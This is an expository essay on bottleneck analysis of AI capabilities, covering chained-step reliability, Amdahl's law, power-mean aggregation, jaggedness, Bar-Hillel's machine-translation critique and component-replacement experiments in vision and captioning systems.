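# Bottleneck Analysis in AI Progress: Finding Which Missing Capabilities Limit Overall Usefulness

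## What makes a missing capability a bottleneck

Bottleneck analysis in AI is the attempt to identify which missing ability most limits a system's usefulness. Current systems do some expert work well but fail at other work that people find easy, so one weakness can keep a system from finishing a job it could otherwise do. Knowing the bottleneck would help forecasters judge how far off a given level of automation is and help developers decide what to work on next.

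Cochrane reviews, a well-known kind of systematic review in medicine, are a good example. A team gathers the studies on a medical question, discards those that do not qualify, extracts the numbers from the rest and combines them. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) describes otto-SR, a workflow of language models that runs from the first search to the final analysis. When screening articles, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant ones, against 81.7% for the usual pair of human reviewers, and rejected irrelevant ones about as reliably as the pair did. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, against 79.7% for people. It reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews in two days, work that Cao estimated would ordinarily take about twelve work-years.

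The workflow still needed a person. *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay by the management scholar Ethan Mollick on One Useful Thing, notes that the system could not open supplementary files or write to a study's authors for unpublished data, both of which human reviewers do routinely. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick concludes that they still rule out full automation because someone who knows how the science is done has to deal with the exceptions.

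Some of this needs discounting. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that the figure of twelve work-years assumes one year per review, and a revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* narrows the aim to screening, data extraction and assessing bias in the studies, which is much less than a whole review. It is also doubtful how far the two gaps are failures of the language model, since a model that can extract data from a paper can presumably draft an email asking for more, and may have lacked an account to send it from.

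### Deficits and bottlenecks

A system has a capability deficit when one of its abilities falls short of what a task or job requires. A bottleneck, or binding deficit, is the deficit whose repair would most increase overall usefulness if nothing else changed. For a single job, the natural measure of usefulness is end-to-end success, which means completing the whole job to a usable standard rather than succeeding on separate parts of it.

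Calling a missing capability a bottleneck is therefore a claim about what would happen if that capability improved. A table of test scores shows where a system is weak, but not how much each weakness limits the system's usefulness, and even the lowest score may not matter. The job may not require that ability, as when a system that hears badly reviews contracts. Or there may be a workaround, where a strong ability or an outside tool covers for the missing one. A language model that multiplies unreliably can use a calculator. Mollick gives an example from office software. When image generators were too poor to draw a slide directly, AI companies had their models write code that assembled the slides. This worked, though the slides were rather dull. Because workarounds often recover only part of the loss, a weakness can remain a partial bottleneck.

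Most workarounds belong to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between measuring a model alone and measuring the system that includes its interfaces and tools, and note that tools could change performance substantially. A model may therefore have a bottleneck in one harness that disappears in another. If the missing email account explains the Cochrane case, that bottleneck came from the harness and was easy to remove.

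### Steps that must all succeed

How much a weakness costs depends on how the parts of a job combine. The harshest common arrangement is a chain of steps in which every one must come out right. Suppose that a job has five steps, that a system succeeds at four of them 99% of the time and at the fifth 60% of the time, and that the failures are independent. The chance of finishing the job is the product:

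0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.58

The system averages 91% across the five steps but completes only 58% of its jobs. Perfecting the four strong steps would raise the completion rate to just 60%, while improving the weak step from 60% to 90% would raise it to 86%.

In general, a small improvement in step i raises the overall success rate P at the rate P/p_i, where p_i is that step's own success rate, so improving the least reliable step always raises P fastest. In the example, one percentage point on the weak step adds 0.96 points to P, compared with 0.58 for a point on a strong step. This difference is fairly modest. The weak step matters mostly because it can improve by forty points, while each strong step can improve by only one.

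Multiplying the success rates is also accurate only if nobody catches and repairs failures. If a checker can recognise a bad result at the fifth step and request one independent retry, that step's success rate rises from 60% to 84%, and the job's from 58% to 81%, even though the model hasn't improved.

Economists know this structure as O-ring production, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI, using the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If an AI system does the middle three steps as one chain, the person checks only the report. Giving the analysis step back to the person would break the chain and add another checkpoint, which takes time. A firm may therefore do best to leave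 a step to AI even when a person does that step better, provided the AI is reliable enough.

The position of a missing capability also matters. In this model, AI can work unsupervised only inside a chain, so a step it cannot do at all does more harm in the middle of a run of suitable steps than at the edge, because it splits the run and adds checks. Demirer and colleagues looked for evidence of this in data that link occupational tasks to ratings of AI's ability and records of AI use. The steps that AI carries out occur in consecutive runs far more often than chance would produce, and AI does a smaller share of the steps in workflows where the suitable ones are scattered. The pattern also appears when similar steps in different workflows are compared, which suggests that it isn't just a result of neighbouring steps resembling each other. The evidence is observational, and for most occupations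 a language model supplied the order of the tasks, though that order agreed substantially with sequences documented by practitioners.

In their model, small improvements in AI may change almost nothing until reliability is high enough to make longer chains worthwhile, and then the best arrangement of the work shifts abruptly. If someone tests for a bottleneck by modestly improving a weak capability and sees no benefit, that is therefore weak evidence that the weakness was harmless.

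The arithmetic of chains also helps explain time horizons, a measure that forecasters use heavily. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. If work came in one-minute steps and a system got each right 99% of the time, its 50% horizon would be about 69 minutes. Raising per-step reliability to 99.9% would extend it to about eleven and a half hours. Real tasks do not divide into such uniform steps, and both people and machines recover from errors. But the example shows how a small gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the horizon, and why a horizon figure alone does not identify which ability failed.

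### The part that does not speed up

Where a person does whatever the system cannot, a deficit costs time. Amdahl's law covers this case. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, and it holds for any job of which only a part gets faster. If a share f of the work speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour job ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8. The other 20 remain, so the job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 20 hours would still be left, so the job could never get more than five times faster.

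The law also shows how a bottleneck moves. The human part took a fifth of the total time before the speed-up and takes 71% of it afterward. Doubling the AI's speed again would cut the total from 28 hours to 24, while halving the human part would cut it to 18.

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's output. If checking took ten hours here, the gain would drop from 3.6 to 2.6. The formula also treats the division of work as fixed, although firms may reorganise a job around the tasks that AI has sped up. Nor does it distinguish whether the last 20 hours are slow because the system lacks an ability or because someone is waiting for a signature.

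### From the average to the minimum

Chains and hours suit a job whose parts are known. Researchers who want to sum up a system's abilities in general, across memory, reasoning, vision and so on, have no such list of steps, and have to make an assumption about compensability: how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. An ordinary average assumes that it can do so fully, point for point. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential, and proposes the power mean instead. For n abilities with scores s_1 to s_n it is

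M_p = ((1/n) × (s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p))^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p goes to negative infinity, the result approaches the minimum, which is the score of the weakest ability.

Differentiating the formula gives what a bottleneck analyst wants to know, the gain in the overall score from a small improvement in ability i:

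(1/n) × (s_i/M_p)^(p−1)

When p = 1, the second factor equals one and every ability counts equally. When p is below 1, an ability counts more the further it is below the mean. The following figures are for four abilities at 90 and one at 10.

| Exponent p | Overall score | Gain per point on a strong ability | Gain per point on the weak ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
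| 0 (geometric mean) | 58 | 0.13 | 1.16 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 35 | 0.03 | 2.40 |
| towards −∞ (minimum) | 10 | 0 | 1 |

A system with the same five scores can look fairly capable or nearly useless depending on p, which no one has measured. Fourati does not claim to know the right p. He averages the result over the range from −1 to 1, because the minimum changes only when the weakest score changes and the ordinary average hides severe failures. That is a reasonable way to report uncertainty, but it does not establish how much strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another in any actual job, and the answer surely differs between jobs.

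The formula also treats every ability as equally relevant. Replacing 1/n with a weight for each ability, based on how much the job uses it, fixes this. An ability with a weight of zero then has no effect, however low its score, as with the contract reviewer's bad hearing. Without weights that fit the job, a low exponent always makes the lowest score look like the bottleneck, even when the job doesn't use that ability.

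### Jaggedness

This kind of unevenness is called jaggedness. A system is jagged when it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find equally hard or easier. The term comes from a field experiment with management consultants, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported in a September 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic business tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar, and how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI would help. The models have changed several times since then, so the results no longer measure what AI can do. The study's lasting contribution is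 the idea that users cannot see where the limits of AI's abilities lie.

Morris and colleagues have since quantified this unevenness with a jaggedness index. For each task, they measure how far the system is above or below the human average, in units of the spread among people, and cap extreme values. The index is the standard deviation of these distances across tasks, so a system that is above or below people by the same amount on every task scores zero. The index cannot identify a bottleneck by itself, because it measures only how uneven performance is. A uniformly poor system scores zero, while a system that beats people at everything by varying margins scores above zero despite having no deficit relative to them.

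Jaggedness nevertheless affects how useful an average score is to a user. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system to a bridge, with pylons where its knowledge is firm and planks across the gaps. Half the gaps are 2 metres long and half are 8, so the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the gap underfoot averages 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate 6 metres would be right to stay off the bridge, even though its average gap is only 5. Doubling the number of pylons would reduce the 6.8 metres to 3.4 and make the crossing acceptable, though the long gaps would still be four times the length of the short ones. General improvement can therefore make a weak area good enough for a job while leaving the profile as uneven as before. This result depends on the assumption that tasks fall evenly along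 the bridge, but people who learn where the gaps are will avoid some of them.

Test designers have a related problem with saturation, when systems score too close to a benchmark's maximum for it to show which is better. A high score on a saturated benchmark is also little evidence of how well a system would do harder work of the same kind.

Opinions differ on whether the unevenness will continue to matter. Mollick reports the writer Tomas Pueyo's view that AI is improving so fast that even its relatively weak areas will overtake people, so jaggedness will remain but become unimportant. Helen Toner gives reasons for doubt in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Developers can train models much more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, than on business strategy. Some work depends on context that nobody has written down. For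 example, a colleague of hers manages research grants through several clumsy university portals, with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to call. Some settings contain adversaries who try to make the system fail, and some work is physical. Toner accepts that AI may get better at all of these, but argues that it will do so at different times and that the order matters. She offers no measurements of how fast each gap is closing, so the talk is more useful for identifying where deficits may persist than for predicting how long they will last.

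### Limits that are not deficits

A system can have every ability a job requires and still not do the job. Mollick's example is drug discovery, where AI might produce ten times as many promising candidates, but clinical trials would still need time to recruit, dose and monitor patients, and regulators would still require human review. Cost can have the same effect. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, because moving from partial to full automation is disproportionately expensive for many tasks. A developer may also lack the computing power to serve everyone who wants a system, and firms may be slow to change their procedures to fit it.

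A rough way to sort these cases is to imagine that the system is free, legal, in unlimited supply and used by people who know how. If it would then do the job, the limit was cost, regulation, compute or adoption. If it would still fail, it lacks a capability, and bottleneck analysis, as the term is used here, is about such deficits.

Missing capabilities are hard to separate cleanly from cost and slow adoption. Greater reliability can often be bought at a high price, so some deficits are partly a matter of cost. There is also disagreement about whether slow adoption reflects missing capabilities. Toner describes an exchange in which one side says that adoption will be slow because workplaces have to adapt. The other replies that this holds only until there are "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does and so would need no adaptation. On the second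 view, slow adoption is itself a symptom of missing capabilities. Toner is sceptical, and expects other changes to have transformed work before such a system arrives.

People have argued about which missing ability most limits AI systems since the machine translation projects of the 1950s, and by 2026 they were arguing about it over AI-written code. Any such claim raises three questions. The first is how its proponents identified the gap, whether from failures in use, an experiment, a profile of scores, or expert judgment. The second is whether the gap was binding, meaning that closing it and changing nothing else would have made the system more useful than any other repair would. The third is whether the fix also improved performance on tasks it was not aimed at, which is called transfer. Without transfer, even a large gain on one ability is progress on that ability alone.

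## Machine translation and the first-step fallacy

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and an IBM 701 printed translations such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". The system had six rules of grammar and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately. IBM reported more than sixty sentences. *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, a later paper by Hutchins, lists 65 from several sources. Some are variants of one another, and most are about chemistry.

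Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, picked sentences with a simple structure, a small vocabulary and little ambiguity, according to Asia Times. Where a word was ambiguous, nearby text determined its meaning. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", but *ugla* always refers to an angle and *uglya* to coal. The preposition *o* can mean "about" or "of", so the programmers attached a code to *nauka* ("science") that made the machine print "of" after it.

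Dostert compared the event to the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk but conceded that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one. He forecast that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages. He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. This guess, 80 times the vocabulary with about 17 times the rules, assumed that the new words would bring no new kind of problem. One reporter predicted that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework", with the right meanings of "taxi" and "apron". Hutchins found no evidence that the researchers had promised this.

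### The box and the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 to study the prospects for machine translation, estimated that the equivalent of about three people worked on it full-time in 1952 and 200 to 250 by the end of 1958. He toured nearly all the major American research centres in late 1958. In his survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that early progress had created an illusion. He said researchers had solved many problems quickly, but those were the easiest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. He believed he could almost prove that fully automatic translation as good as a qualified translator's was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

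The argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In its example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where children play. Any reader of English picks the enclosure at once, and he asked how a program could do the same.

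A dictionary lists both meanings but gives no reason to prefer either. Grammar doesn't help, because both are nouns and both fit the sentence. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had prompted much of the early research, had suggested looking at enough words on either side, but that doesn't help here because the story doesn't give the size of anything. Bar-Hillel also pointed out that "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a method that only checks which words appear nearby will get one of them wrong.

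Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen. The text doesn't state this fact about objects, so a rule for "pen" would have nothing to refer to, whereas a rule for *ugl-* could refer to the ending punched on the card.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine such facts. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he thought absurd. People know far more than anyone could list, because they infer facts as they need them. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five and fewer than nine. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

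Bar-Hillel also thought that partial success made the remaining work look smaller than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of word meanings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but a random guess among the rest has only a 1 in 81 chance of being right. He borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that once 80% of the work is done, the rest will take only a quarter of the effort already spent.

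### How much the gap mattered in 1960

The pen sentence shows that machines lacked a capability, but not how much this limited their usefulness. Bar-Hillel said he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. He argued that if they occurred at all, a human editor would have to check the output, much as rare exceptions kept a person involved in the Cochrane reviews. His evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Human translators make mistakes too, and he said he was comparing their average performance with the machine's. By that standard, rare ambiguities rule out full automation only if they push the machine's overall error rate above the translator's, and a single example can't establish that.

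Other obstacles were probably larger at the time. Besides cases like the pen, Bar-Hillel estimated that the best available methods left at least five or six words in an average twenty-word scientific sentence with several possible translations. His first requirement for commercial translation was a machine that could read print. Punching Russian text onto cards could cost half a cent a word, while a human translator charged between one and three cents a word for the whole job. Giving a 1960 system knowledge of the world and changing nothing else would therefore not have made it very useful. As a workaround, Bar-Hillel recommended that the machine let a human editor choose among several translations of a doubtful word. He preferred this to smooth output with errors that readers might not notice.

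Some researchers, including Oettinger (1963), who had built an early mechanical dictionary, accepted the main outlines of his critique. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) estimated that five government agencies had invested about $16 million in machine translation over ten years. In November 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) released *Language and Machines*, the result of a two-year study. It recommended that the government withdraw support from machine translation in favour of more theoretical work such as computational linguistics, according to a news article by Titus (1967), which also described bitter debate over the report.

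By then, twelve years after the demonstration, Dostert's forecast had clearly failed. But ALPAC's advice was about what to fund, so it is poor evidence on whether anyone could ever close the gap Bar-Hillel had described.

### The first-step fallacy

In 2012 Dreyfus returned to this history and described a "first-step fallacy", crediting the idea to Bar-Hillel. People who commit it treat a limited early success as though it guaranteed the last step. Dreyfus's comparison was with someone who climbs a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. Applied to machine translation, the argument is:

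1. Early success is evidence about the remaining distance only if the last step is of the same kind as the first.
2. The early steps in machine translation needed dictionaries and grammar, while the last ones needed knowledge of the world.
3. So the early success was no evidence that fully automatic, high-quality translation was near.

The opening premise is slightly too strong. An early success is evidence that a goal is near to the extent that the success was more likely if the goal was near than if it was far off. If researchers had a 90% chance of solving the easy problems in either case, solving them is no evidence either way. If the chance was 90% with the goal near and 60% with it far off, solving them multiplies the odds that the goal is near by 1.5. Success on easy problems is therefore usually weak evidence rather than none. A field's record of getting past unfamiliar obstacles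 should also count for something.

The premise about translation was true of the programs that Bar-Hillel examined. But whether two steps are of the same kind depends on the method. A Russian noun ending and the size of a toy box are very different to someone writing rules by hand, but both are patterns in the text for a program that learns to predict words from a huge amount of it. Bar-Hillel could judge the steps by the methods he knew, but not by methods that nobody had invented. Equally, Dostert had no grounds to expect such a method within five years.

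Slow progress can mislead, just as early success can. Dreyfus found in 1965 that computer chess had also begun with impressive results and then stalled. One celebrated program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was wrong about the date, but a computer did beat the reigning champion in 1997.

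It follows from the premises that Dostert's forecast was unsupported, but not that it was false, because a forecast made for bad reasons can still come true. The same limit applies when people find new gaps in forecasts of automated coding, or when AI systems beat a benchmark without wider gains.

Bar-Hillel's conclusion that fully automatic translation would never arrive required a further premise, that no program could have the necessary knowledge. He defended this premise largely on the grounds that he could not see how a program would have it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. The same objection applies to Bar-Hillel, who had claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen".

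### How later systems acquired the knowledge

Margaret Masterman (1959) gave an early reply to Bar-Hillel's example, proposing to find what his awkward sentences had in common and deal with those features. But she was defending "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation, a lower target than the one he had called unattainable. In the 1980s some researchers did try to supply machines with organised knowledge of the world. The methods that replaced theirs learned from large collections of translated text, first with statistical models and then with neural networks.

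These methods did not solve the problem immediately. Sixty years after the original argument, *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of 1,200 Chinese sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect English translation. The sentences come in pairs that use the same ambiguous word or structure in different senses. For example, one Chinese word means "attack" in a sentence about an army and an enemy building, and "research" in a sentence about people spending two years on a technical problem. Neural translation systems were at most 60.1% accurate on the test, compared with 50% for random guessing.

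General language models did better on a related test. He and colleagues used the 1,124 items in which the English alone showed which translation made sense, and checked whether a language model gave the sensible one a higher score. BERT-large, which was trained on ordinary text rather than translations, was right 71.2% of the time overall and 81.8% on ambiguous words. Its task was easier than that of the translation systems, because it didn't have to process the Chinese. Still, the result suggests that by learning to predict ordinary text it had picked up much of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought would need an encyclopedia. In 2023 Liu, Wang and colleagues confirmed in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* that adding such pretrained knowledge to neural translation systems was effective.

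Weaver was therefore partly right that text could settle the meaning. John's story doesn't give the sizes of boxes and pens, but an enormous number of other texts contain indirect evidence of them. This is also a case of transfer, because training on general text improved the translation of ambiguous words without being aimed at that problem.

Large language models have since taken over much of the field. Most entries in the 2025 general translation task at the Workshops on Machine Translation were based on them, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025). They often correctly translate phrases whose meaning depends on background knowledge. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) gives the example of a figurative Chinese expression for leaving a secure job to go into private business, which DeepSeek-R1 translated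 as "ventured into business".

It is harder to say how often they fail, because the scores in two papers don't count how often a model chose the right meaning. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports no significant difference between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on He and colleagues' sentences. On those with ambiguous words, DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.3 and GPT-4o scored 84.8 on one automatic measure of translation quality. Such measures can mark down a good translation for differing from the reference. For example, "The orchard farmers are harvesting" scored below a wordier version that was probably worse. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), the newer GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on two quality measures for commonsense translation and better on a third.

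Giving models more time to think makes little difference. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (Li, Ji and Tiedemann, 2025) tested twelve reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When Grok-3-Mini switched from low to high effort, its score rose by 0.45 points out of 100 on He and colleagues' sentences with ambiguous words and fell by 0.78 on one of the two sets with ambiguous structure. Most of the remaining errors probably don't come from too little deliberation, although the score measures overall quality and could miss a single corrected word.

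Even a direct count of errors would need care. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), a study of how language models handle ambiguous English words, found clear differences between smaller and larger models, but some of the apparent errors involved ambiguous labels or disagreement over how finely to divide a word's meanings. Bar-Hillel's sentence is no longer a fair test, because it is very likely in current models' training data along with the answer. The same may be true of He and colleagues' sentences, which have been public for years.

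### Bar-Hillel's two claims

Bar-Hillel was right that a gap existed. Translation programs in 1960 lacked the knowledge readers use to understand the pen sentence, and more words and rules of the same sort would not have supplied it. The poor results in 2020 show that the problem outlasted several changes of method.

Bar-Hillel was wrong that nobody could close the gap, at least for sentences like his. Language models now resolve many such ambiguities, although no one has written out the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens for them. He had considered only knowledge that people would have to write down for the machine, and missed that it could learn from text written for other purposes. In places he claimed only that full automation was out of the question "for the foreseeable future", and this held up well. Whether current systems match a qualified translator across all kinds of documents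 is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing their errors over whole documents, not just on one kind of ambiguity.

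## Replacing one component to find the weak one

Bar-Hillel could show that translation programs lacked knowledge of the world, but he couldn't measure how much better they would have been with it. The most direct way to measure this is to replace one component of a system with a better one, leave the others as they are, and check how much more often the whole job succeeds. The better component doesn't have to exist as software, because a person can do its work during the experiment.

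Computer-vision researchers ran such experiments in the 2010s, when their programs consisted of separate stages with clear inputs and outputs. The programs are obsolete, but the experiments still show how the method works and how its results can mislead.

### People standing in for software

In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) studied programs that find people in photographs. These programs worked in four stages. They extracted simple features such as edges, used these to detect body parts, scored whether the parts formed a plausible arrangement, and removed duplicate detections of the same person. Parikh and Zitnick paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to do some of the stages while software did the rest.

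To replace the part detector, human workers viewed small patches of photographs in random order and labeled each one as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, other body part or no person. Ten workers labeled each patch, and the software used their answers to look for whole people. The test set had 50 photographs from the standard INRIA collection, which showed 132 people, and 100 from the harder PASCAL collection, which showed 139.

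The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. Software alone scored 0.71 on the INRIA photographs and 0.46 on the PASCAL ones. Having humans detect the body parts raised the PASCAL score by as much as 0.24, and having them handle duplicates and context raised it by up to 0.15. Replacing the software's model of how body parts fit together made no consistent difference. So among the stages tested, part detection was the bottleneck on hard photographs.

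This comparison is fair only if the people get no more information than the stage they replace. A worker who sees a whole photograph can find the arms easily, but that is little evidence of how well anyone could recognise an arm from a small patch. Parikh and Zitnick explain in *Human-Debugging of Machines* that this rule is hard to follow because software often works on long lists of numbers that people can't read. In one experiment they turned such lists into pictures, and workers scored 34% with coloured bars and 50% with a heat map of the same numbers.

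People may do poorly at a stage because of how the information is displayed to them. Workers who replaced the model of how body parts fit together saw only coloured patches marking likely heads, torsos and limbs, without the photograph. Parikh and Zitnick say it is an open question whether a better display would have improved the result, so their finding that this stage hardly mattered is weaker than their finding that part detection mattered.

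People who did the whole task from colour or greyscale photographs also beat every combination of human and software stages. Some of the gap may therefore have come from how the program divided the task, which replacing one stage at a time can't reveal.

### Accuracy of a part and value to the whole

In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding*, Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues (2014) found that it can be a mistake to skip the experiment and simply improve the component with the lowest score. They studied a program that labelled each region of a photograph (as grass, cow, sky and so on), detected objects and identified the type of scene. Each of these judgements influenced the others.

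When workers saw small regions in isolation, they labelled 72.2% correctly, compared with 77.4% for the software. Yet putting the workers' less accurate labels into the full program raised its labelling accuracy from 77.2% to 82.3%. People were considerably better than the software at recognising scenes (90.4% against 81.8%), but replacing the program's scene recognition with theirs had little effect on the labelling.

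The workers' labels helped because the workers made different mistakes from the software. The software labelled each region using a large window around it, so it confused things that appear side by side, such as birds and grass or cars and roads. The workers confused things that look alike, such as boats and aeroplanes. The rest of the program could use one set of labels to correct the other.

Mottaghi and colleagues reached this explanation after several others had failed. One was that people did better because they could see how large each region was, but giving the software this information lowered its accuracy to 75.2%. They then added a second software labeller that looked at much smaller windows. It was slightly less accurate than the original on its own, but with both labellers the full program reached 79.6% without human help, recovering almost half of the gain from the human labels.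 This result is stronger evidence than the original swap because it shows that a repair based on the diagnosis worked.

Some researchers replace a component's output with the correct answer instead of a person's answer, which can overstate what any real improvement could achieve. When Mottaghi and colleagues gave the program the true location of each object, its labelling accuracy was 80.8%. Adding the true outlines raised accuracy to 84.5%, but adding outlines that people traced from the segment boundaries available to the software left it unchanged. Those boundaries may not have contained enough information to produce better outlines.

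### Choosing what to repair

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used the method to rank possible repairs to a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image. A language model, much simpler than today's, turned these words into 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then chose the caption that best matched the image.

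Online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 photographs. The remaining components then ran on the corrected output, and workers rated the final captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the visual detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting all three components and rating the results cost $1,850, probably far less than building one better component would.

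The language model's low figure, a gain of 1.5 points, measures only the effect of removing bad captions. Workers could delete captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, but they couldn't write new ones. A model that wrote better captions might have helped much more, and Nushi and colleagues recommend pairing a better detector with a more capable language model. The reranker's figure is also limited, because workers could choose only from the system's ten best captions, and for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found none of them suitable.

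### Why a repair can do nothing or make things worse

Improving one component doesn't help if a later component can't use the improvement. In one of the captioning examples, the detector correctly listed a horse, but the scene was so unusual that the language model produced no caption describing it. A better word list from the detector couldn't have helped with that photograph.

Correcting one component can also make the final output worse. In another photograph, of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a worse caption, about a person. Across all 1,000 photographs, correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference is only seven photographs and could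 be chance, but the individual cases show how a correction can do harm.

A mismatch between components can have the same effect. Parikh and Zitnick's workers labelled arms and legs without marking them as left or right. Even when their labels were nearly perfect, the software that assembled the parts sometimes failed because it couldn't tell the two sides apart.

Replacing two components can even help less than replacing either one alone. Mottaghi and colleagues studied a program that labelled small regions of a scene and the larger regions containing them. Using human labels for the small regions raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.3%, and using them for the large regions raised it to 81.2%. Using them for both raised it to only 78.9%, because the program no longer had two different sets of mistakes to compare. When the researchers removed the direct link between the two levels, using human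 labels for only the small regions lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.3%.

After every swap, they also let the program relearn how much weight to give each component. This no longer holds everything else fixed, but without it a good replacement can look bad because the other components are still adjusted to the faults of the old one. A repair's effect today may differ from its effect once the rest of the system has adapted, so a researcher has to decide which to measure.

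### Replacing parts singly and in pairs

Testing components one at a time can be misleading, as this invented example shows. A company uses AI to answer customers' questions. A search tool finds the relevant policy, a writer drafts a reply, and a checker decides whether to send it. The system handles 40 of every 100 questions correctly. The middle column of the table counts the questions where exactly the listed parts are at fault, and the last column gives the success rate after replacing those parts with perfect versions.

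| Parts | Questions with exactly these at fault | Success rate after replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% |
| Search tool | 10 | 50% |
| Writer | 5 | 45% |
| Checker | 15 | 55% |
| Search tool and writer | 20 | 75% |
| Search tool and checker | 0 | 65% |
| Writer and checker | 5 | 65% |
| All three | 5 | 100% |

Replacing the checker gives the largest single gain, so the checker is the bottleneck. But the best pair to replace is the search tool and the writer. A company that repaired the checker first would reach at most 65% after two repairs, while one that repaired the search tool and the writer would reach 75%.

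The difference comes from the 20 questions where both the search tool and the writer fail. Repairing either one alone does nothing for these questions. The interaction between two repairs is the gain from making both, minus the gains from making each separately:

35 − 10 − 5 = 20

The checker contributes to 25 of the 60 failures, while the search tool and the writer contribute to 35 each, so counting faults would also have ranked the checker below both. Replacing the checker still gives the largest single gain because it is more often the only component at fault.

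The example assumes that swapping in a perfect part never lowers the success rate. Suppose the old search tool always put a page of irrelevant notices before the policy, and the writer had learned to skip the first page. A perfect search tool would return only the policy, the writer would skip it, and the success rate would fall until someone retrained the writer.

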